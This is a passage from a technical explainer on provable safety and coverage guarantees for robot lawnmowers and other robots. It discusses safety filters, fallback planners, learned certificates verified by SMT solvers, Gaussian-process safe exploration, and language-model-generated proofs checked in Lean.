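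The drawback is that the network has no influence inside the cells, where a mower spends most of its time, and has nothing to learn on an open lawn with only one cell. *End-to-End Framework for Robot Lawnmower Coverage Path Planning using Cellular Decomposition* (2025), for instance, covers obstacle-free cells with simple zigzags.

### Safe but stuck

An end-to-end policy behind a collision filter has no such protection. Suppose the policy steers the mower towards an uncut strip along a wall, and the filter stops it 3 cm away. A deterministic policy is then stuck in the shortest kind of loop. It outputs the same speed at every step and the filter blocks it each time, so the mower stays safe but never finishes.

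The remedy is to monitor progress and let a complete planner take over when it stops. The following algorithm is a construction from known parts, not a published method with test results:

1. Count the uncovered cells that the planner can reach safely. Call this number U.
2. Let the policy drive through the filter while U keeps falling.
3. If U has not fallen for K seconds, let the planner drive the mower to the nearest uncovered cell and cover it. Then return control to the policy.
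4. Stop when U reaches zero.

If there are N cells and the planner needs at most P seconds to reach and cover any one of them, each cell adds at most K seconds of waiting and one trip by the planner. The mower therefore finishes within N × (K + P) seconds, whatever the network does.

For a 500-square-metre lawn with K set to one minute, the bound is about 423 days, which is finite but too long to be useful in practice. Waiting accounts for only four of those days. The rest comes from the worst-case trips that also made the general bound for classical planners so loose.

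A deadline gives a much better bound. For example, the mower could switch permanently after an hour to a planner that treats the whole lawn as uncut. The online method that Gabriely and Rimon published in 2003 drives at most twice the minimum distance. Here that limit is 3.4 km, or 3.6 hours at top speed, so the whole run takes at most 4.6 hours, not counting turns and recharging. On an open lawn the same method needs only about 1.9 hours, for a total of about 2.9 hours. If the policy finishes within the first hour, the planner never runs.

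C\*, the planner by Shen and colleagues, is another candidate, but its published proof does not include a comparable time limit.

The planner must also work within the filter's limits, or it will get stuck in the same place. In the wall example, the filter lets the mower drive alongside the wall only if the gap is at least 3 cm. If the mower can also stray 3 cm from its path, the planner has to leave a gap of 6 cm. The mower might then drift 3 cm the other way, leaving an uncut strip of up to 9 cm. Along all four walls of a room 5 metres square, that strip would cover 7.1% of the floor. Without the filter, the tracking error bound alone would leave 6 cm. The extra 3 cm is there because the tracker and the filter both allow for the same slip, and designing them together could avoid some of it.

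### What a filter costs

Filters often intervene when there is no danger. According to Kim and colleagues, many filters test safety by checking whether a particular backup remains possible, so they can block a safe action because the backup is clumsy. PL-CBF reduces this problem by including the policy's own planned behaviour in its library. A hard guarantee can still cause delays. In Krasowski's example, a vehicle must slow down to let another pass, so it reaches its goal later than it would without the guarantee. If safety is defined badly, standing still may be the only action the filter can verify.

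Every filter also needs a model. The mower's filter needs one that describes how quickly the mower can brake and how much it can slip, even if the policy learned without such a model. This model is much smaller than the one needed to verify the policy, because it can leave out the network and the pattern of cut grass.

The filter also depends on perception. Kim and colleagues assume that the robot's estimate of the safe area is already cautious enough to allow for sensor errors, and they leave proving this to other methods. If the lidar beam passes through a closed glass door, the filter calculates a safe speed as if the door were open.

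A policy trained without its filter faces another kind of distribution shift. In training, the mower moved forward whenever the policy commanded it to. Behind a filter, it may slow down or stop instead, which can create situations the policy never had to handle. Training with the filter in place avoids this mismatch and can also speed up learning. Krasowski found that policies trained with verified safe actions usually learned at least as fast as those that received only penalties for unsafe behaviour. But the designer then has to retrain, or at least retest, the policy whenever the filter changes.

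### Bumpers, blades and the law

Commercial mowers already separate safety from navigation. The international standard for robotic battery-powered mowers, IEC 60335-2-107, includes requirements for detecting obstructions and for stopping the blade when someone lifts the mower. These functions act like a simple filter, since the blade of a lifted mower has to stop whatever the navigation software does.

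An obstruction sensor may respond only after contact, so the design has to limit the harm a contact can do rather than prevent all contact. The blade's stopping time also matters. If the blade took two seconds to stop and the mower kept moving at 26 cm per second, the mower would travel 52 cm with the blade still turning. Neither kind of sensor helps with completeness, which for a lawn mower is a matter of product quality rather than safety.

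In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive from January 2027. It requires an independent body, not just the manufacturer, to assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If such a function is built into a machine, this assessment covers only the system that performs it. The regulation also requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.

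This gives manufacturers a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety functions. If a learned policy only chooses where to mow, while conventional sensors and software stop the blade and prevent dangerous movements, the policy probably falls outside the special category. But a network that recognises children and decides whether to stop the blade performs a safety function. It would almost certainly count as self-evolving if it kept learning in the garden, but this is less clear if the manufacturer freezes its weights before sale.

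## Learned components that carry their own proof

Safety filters and fallback planners need no proof about the network they guard, but for some learned components designers can prove a bound directly. They use a certificate, a mathematical function whose properties, once checked, imply the guarantee. The storage function behind a tracking error bound is one example. Networks can learn both the controller and the certificate, because the proof depends only on whether the certificate passes the check.

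### Training a tracker together with its bound

Computing a storage function on a grid becomes intractable beyond about five variables, and sum-of-squares methods need polynomial equations. Li and colleagues avoid both limits by jointly training a tracking controller, a storage function V, and an ellipsoid that bounds the tracking error.

V must fall whenever it is 1 or more, for every allowed planner input and disturbance, and every error with V at most 1 must lie inside the ellipsoid. The region where V is at most 1 can have an awkward shape, and the ellipsoid gives the planner a simple one to add around obstacles. Training works as follows:

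1. The program draws random errors, planner inputs and disturbances. A slower, model predictive controller supplies examples of good commands.
2. Training penalises samples that break either condition, a large ellipsoid, and commands that differ from the examples.
3. An SMT solver, a program that can search whole ranges of values for a solution to a set of formulas, looks for a counterexample to either condition.
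4. If it finds one, the program adds it to the samples and trains again. If the solver proves that there is none, training stops.

The guarantee comes entirely from the solver's last answer. If the loop stops because it reaches its round limit, the networks have no proof.

Li and colleagues tried the method on three simulated vehicles.

| Vehicle | Variables in the full model | Variables in the planner's model |
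|---|---|---|
| Simple car | 4 | 2 |
| Car with tyre forces | 6 | 3 |
| Quadrotor in light wind | 10 | 3 |

All three vehicles followed their plans closely, and the quadrotor flew safely past obstacles that the planner had enlarged by the learned bound. But Li and colleagues don't report the size of the bounds or the training time, so it is unclear whether learning improves on the grid method, which took 12 hours to compute a 0.9-metre bound for a ten-variable quadrotor. They also don't report the solver's final result for any vehicle. For the car with tyre forces, they say that retraining on counterexamples substantially reduced the share of random samples that broke the conditions, but a finished proof requires that share to be zero.

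The solver searches only a limited range of errors. This is enough to prove that the error stays inside the bound if the range contains the whole region where V is at most 1. V includes a term δ × |x|², where x is the error and δ is a small constant, so |x| is at most 1/√δ in that region. With δ = 0.01, a search out to 10 units is enough. The search does not show that the robot recovers from larger errors.

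The solver's precision is also limited. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains that when such a solver reports no solution, this proves that none exists, but a solution it does report may satisfy only a slightly loosened version of the formulas. Suppose V always falls by at least 0.0005 per second and the solver's tolerance is 0.001. The solver may then keep reporting false counterexamples, and the loop may never finish.

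Tracking error bounds avoid one common difficulty because they require nothing of V for errors well inside the region. A proof that the error shrinks all the way to zero must also cover tiny errors, for which V hardly changes. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) covers a small ball around zero with a separate calculation, and notes that solvers are still prone to fail near the ball's edge.

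Designers can also choose networks that are easier to check. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that many control proofs require showing that a function stays positive over a range of states. The verifier computes a lower bound for the function on each piece of the range, and splits any piece where the bound is too low to prove that the function is positive there. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up verification by using networks with known bounds on their slope and curvature.

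For example, suppose the function equals 0.1 at its lowest point and its slope never exceeds 10. From these facts alone, the verifier can prove that the function is positive within 0.01 of that point. If it can also use the fact that the slope is zero there and changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, it can extend the proof to a distance of 0.14. With five variables, one piece of the larger size replaces more than half a million of the smaller ones.

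### A small tracker behind a large planner

Nath and colleagues' method, SaGe-MP, uses a planner too large to verify, such as a diffusion model or a model that plans from a picture and a written instruction. The planner proposes a path, and a small network follows it. The verifier treats the path as a fixed list of numbers, so the proof doesn't involve the planner's millions of parameters. For each step, the verifier computes a set containing every state the robot could reach from anywhere in a small starting box. If these sets avoid all obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal area, SaGe-MP adds the path to a library of certified paths.

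In the largest example, a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables flew for five seconds around a sphere with a 1-metre radius. The tracking network had two hidden layers of eight neurons each, and the proof took 36 minutes. For a simple ground robot, certifying a ten-second path took 101 seconds. At that rate, certifying a 68-minute mowing run in ten-second pieces would take over 11 hours. The end of each piece would also have to fit inside the starting box of the next, and the mower would need the whole path in advance.

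A mower in an unmapped garden therefore needs reusable path segments. Once the sets for a collection of paths have been computed, checking them against new obstacles takes about an eighth of a second. The mower could keep a library of certified passes and turns, much like Majumdar and Tedrake's funnel libraries, and test them against its map as it goes.

The proofs can catch failures that tests would miss. On one path, a million random simulations produced seven collisions, so a test of 300 runs would have had a 99.8% chance of finding none. The verifier's sets touched the obstacle, so the path got no certificate. These sets are larger than the true ones, so touching the obstacle does not prove that a collision can happen, but in this case the simulations showed that it can.

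Nath and colleagues also tested a learned safety filter whose training enforced the barrier condition only at sampled states. Of 1,000 simulated runs with this filter, 46.4% were safe. A network trained to be a certificate gives no guarantee until its conditions have also been verified for the states between the samples.

Following the picture-based planner's proposed paths directly was safe in only 16% of 50 trials. The certified paths are safe from every state in their starting box, and a real wheeled robot stayed inside its computed sets. The robot loses some freedom because it drives the certified path nearest to the planner's proposal instead of the proposal itself.

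These proofs assume that the obstacles, the equations of motion and a limit on disturbances are known. Nath and colleagues also certified paths using a second network that had learned the equations from data. Such a proof applies to the real robot only if the network's error stays within the disturbance limit. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* likewise states that its certificates are exactly as strong as the bound on the model's error.

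### Learning which places are safe

A Gaussian process can bound the error of an estimate learned from data. It is a probability model for an unknown function, such as the depth of a lake at each point. From noisy measurements at some points, it calculates a mean and a standard deviation for every other point. A formula called the kernel sets how closely the values at two points are related, so each measurement reduces the uncertainty most at nearby points.

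*Near-Optimal Multi-Agent Learning for Safe Coverage Control* (Prajapat, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) applies this to a team of drones that monitors gorilla nests and must avoid bad weather. One Gaussian process estimates the density of nests, and another estimates a safety function q, which is zero or more wherever a drone can fly safely. In coverage control, each drone chooses one place to watch from and covers the area around it, unlike a mower, which has to pass over every point.

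The SafeMaC algorithm keeps a cautious map of places that are certainly safe and an optimistic map of places that might be. If q is at least 2 at some place and can change by at most 0.5 per metre, every place within 4 metres is certainly safe. The drones fly only within the cautious map but choose targets from the optimistic one. If a target is not yet certainly safe, they take measurements at safe places where the readings could extend the cautious map towards it.

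By the main theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, no drone ever visits an unsafe place. After a finite number of measurements, the team also covers at least 63% of what the best safe placement would cover, minus a chosen tolerance. The 63% comes from placing the drones one at a time, each where it adds the most coverage. Guaranteeing a better fraction is NP-hard even when the density is known.

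The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- Both unknown functions are smooth enough that their norm, a measure of roughness that depends on the kernel, is below a known number B.
- The designer knows how fast q can change with distance.
- Measurement errors are independent and Gaussian, with a known variance.
- Every drone starts in a safe place and moves exactly as commanded.

The assumption about q is certain to hold in some cases. In one test, q depends on the distance to the nearest obstacle, which can't change by more than a metre when the drone moves a metre. But firm lawn can turn into bog within 10 cm, and a limit based on the firm part would then mark the bog as safe. Prajapat and colleagues state that their guarantees do not apply to functions less regular than they assume.

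Measurement errors are not independent if, for example, all the readings share one satellite positioning error. Taking more readings then does not reduce that error, but the Gaussian process's estimate of its uncertainty still shrinks.

The number B is the hardest to justify, because a function can have a narrow spike between any finite set of measurements. It also makes the theorem very cautious, since the theorem uses a range of more than B standard deviations on each side of the mean, whereas the experiments used 3. One experiment drew random functions on a grid of 900 cells. Such a function typically has a norm of about √900 = 30, so the theorem would need ranges at least ten times as wide. With 3 standard deviations, about one of the 900 cells would be less safe than its lower limit even if the model were right. Prajapat and colleagues report that 3 was enough for safety in practice,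 but the theorem does not cover that choice.

In simulations with three drones, SafeMaC covered about as much as a method that first explores the whole safe area, and it used measurements up to 50% more efficiently. A version without deliberate exploration got stuck at much lower coverage.

### Surveys that skip predictable ground

A boat mapping a lake bed can skip places whose depth it can predict from nearby measurements. *Informative Path Planning with Guaranteed Estimation Uncertainty* (Jakkala, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a coverage problem. The boat first takes measurements along a short pilot path, and a program learns a kernel from them. The program then works out which points each possible measurement would cover.

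Here a point counts as covered when the variance of its estimated depth is at most a target T. Write k(c, v) for the covariance between the depths at c and v, and s² for the variance of the measurement noise. After one measurement at c, the variance at v is

k(v, v) − k(c, v)² / (k(c, c) + s²).

Requiring this to be at most T gives the smallest covariance at which a measurement at c covers v. More measurements never increase the variance, so covering every point once is enough.

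Suppose the variance is 1 everywhere before the survey, the noise variance is 0.01 and the target variance is 0.5. One measurement then covers a point if the covariance between that point and the measured location is at least 0.71. With a common bell-shaped kernel and a correlation length of 5 metres, this includes every point within 4.1 metres, so the measurement acts much like a tool with that coverage radius.

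The formula doesn't contain the measured depths, so the program can check the whole plan before the boat leaves. The algorithm, GreedyCover, repeatedly picks the measuring point that covers the largest number of points not yet covered, then finds a short route through the points it picked. The number of measuring points is at most 1 + ln m times the minimum, where m is the largest number of points that one measurement covers. This guarantee doesn't cover the length of the route.

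On one set of terrain data, GreedyCover planned 87 measuring points and a 210-metre route. HexCover, an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee, needed 437 points and 784 metres because it assumes that the terrain is equally predictable everywhere and so treated all of it like the roughest part. Both met the variance target, but the extra measurements made HexCover's map more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.11 compared with 0.22 for GreedyCover.

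The guarantee bounds the uncertainty the model calculates, which equals the expected squared error only if the model is right. If the true correlation length in the example is 2.5 metres instead of 5, the variance at the edge of the 4.1-metre disc is 0.94 instead of 0.5. A pilot path over the smooth part of a lake bed could easily lead to this mistake. Jakkala and colleagues name a wrong kernel as a central limitation and note that the guarantee holds only at a finite set of points.

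In their field trials, a surface boat on a lake strayed from its path but still met the target. In the sea off Barbados, strong currents pushed an underwater robot off course, and it missed the target at some points. A bound on tracking error could address this. If the robot were guaranteed to stay within half a metre of its path, the program could plan with discs of 3.6 metres instead of 4.1, but it would need roughly 30% more measuring points.

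This approach does not help a mower, which must pass over all the grass it has to cut. It would also be a dangerous way to clear mines, because their positions may not follow any smooth pattern.

### Learning how the robot moves

The unknown function can also be the robot's equations of motion. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns these equations while the robot is working, and applies it to car racing and drone flight. Naveed and colleagues' Dual-gatekeeper narrows down quantities such as friction in a similar way, but this method treats the whole function as unknown.

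The program keeps track of all the models of the robot's motion that fit the measurements so far. It accepts a plan only if, under every such model, the robot obeys all constraints and can end in a set of states known to be safe. Among the acceptable plans, it looks for one that takes the robot through poorly understood states under at least one of the models. The robot then either follows the predicted path and takes new measurements at those states, or ends up somewhere else, and the difference shows where the model was wrong. Nobody has to put the robot back at its starting point in either case.

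The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot obeys its constraints at all times and learning ends after a limited number of rounds. The final policy then earns nearly as much reward as the best policy that could have been found by exploring safely. Halving the tolerance on what the robot learns at least quadruples the limit on the number of rounds.

The assumptions are similar to those for SafeMaC, with some additions. The equations must have a norm below a known number, and the noise must be bounded. The robot must start in a set of safe states where it can remain indefinitely and travel between any two states within a fixed time. The result about reward also requires the robot to know its own motion in that set to within a small tolerance.

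A mower could meet most of these conditions on an even lawn, where its safe set might be a clear patch around the charging station. A kerb or wet leaves would violate the smoothness assumption, because grip changes abruptly at the edge.

However, the method can't handle the whole coverage task. Its reward depends only on the robot's state and action, so rewarding the robot for cutting new grass requires including the coverage map in the state. Because cut grass stays cut, the robot then can't meet the requirement that it be able to return to earlier states, which is also a problem for domain randomization. "Nearly optimal" also refers to a planning horizon of fixed length, not to finishing the lawn.

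### Leaving the route to a planner

None of the learned components in these methods plans an entire coverage path. The trackers follow a path from a planner and correct errors over the next few moments. SafeMaC and GreedyCover learn functions of position, and conventional algorithms then choose where to go. The trackers have at most 12 state variables, compared with more than 12,000 inputs for the end-to-end mower. The Gaussian processes may have to represent complicated functions, but a stated assumption limits their error.

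A mower built this way could use C\* to choose its route, a certified network to follow it and a Gaussian process to learn how much the wheels slip. If learning lowers the slip limit from 3 cm per second to 1 cm per second, the tracking error bound in the one-dimensional example falls from 3 cm to 1 cm. In a room 5 metres square, the strip along the walls that may go uncut shrinks from 4.7% of the floor to 1.6%. The completeness proof for the route doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on the network.

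This design limits the policy's freedom to choose the robot's speeds directly, which was part of the appeal of end-to-end learning. A learned tracker still controls the speeds, but only to keep the robot close to a path chosen separately.

### Proofs written by AI

Finding a certificate used to require an expert to make a good guess. In LLM2Cert, a system by Cao and colleagues, a language model proposes the certificate and, where needed, the controller. SMT solvers check the statements that must hold. If the solvers can't prove or disprove a statement, the language model writes a proof in Lean, a programming language with a small, trusted program that checks every step.

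One of their examples has two variables, x₁ and x₂. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a disc of radius 1 centred on the point (2, 2). The language model proposed a controller and the certificate W = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside a circle of radius 1. The proof consists of four statements:

1. The controller never exceeds its limits.
2. W is at least zero at every possible starting point.
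3. W is negative everywhere in the forbidden disc.
4. Wherever W is zero, it is increasing.

The last statement means that the system always moves back inwards when it gets to the circle, so it can never reach the forbidden disc. Solvers proved the first three statements. The fourth involves a cosine and an unlimited range of values, and the only suitable solver timed out after 30 seconds. The language model's first two Lean proofs contained errors. Its third passed, and showed that W increases at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

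LLM2Cert produced fully proved certificates for 81 of 105 problems (77%), compared with 60% when the model had a single attempt without feedback. For 22 of the 81, solvers alone could not complete the proof. Most of the problems are small, and only 25 have five or more variables. A mower's tracking error has five variables, which is within the tested range, but the coverage map has far more than any problem tested.

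General theorems need to be proved only once. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) presents a library of them, including theorems about stability. It stresses that definitions must accurately capture the intended concepts, because Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement as written. If "covered" is defined badly, a robot mower could satisfy a proven coverage guarantee and still leave grass uncut.

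Machine-checked proofs also exist for software, including the seL4 operating system kernel and the CompCert compiler. A similar proof could show that a mower's program implements C\* correctly, which the published theorem assumes.

Machine-checked proofs make certificates easier to find and to trust, but they don't supply the physical facts that the certificates depend on. A proof that a mower stays within 3 cm of its path still needs a limit on wheel slip, which someone has to measure on wet grass.
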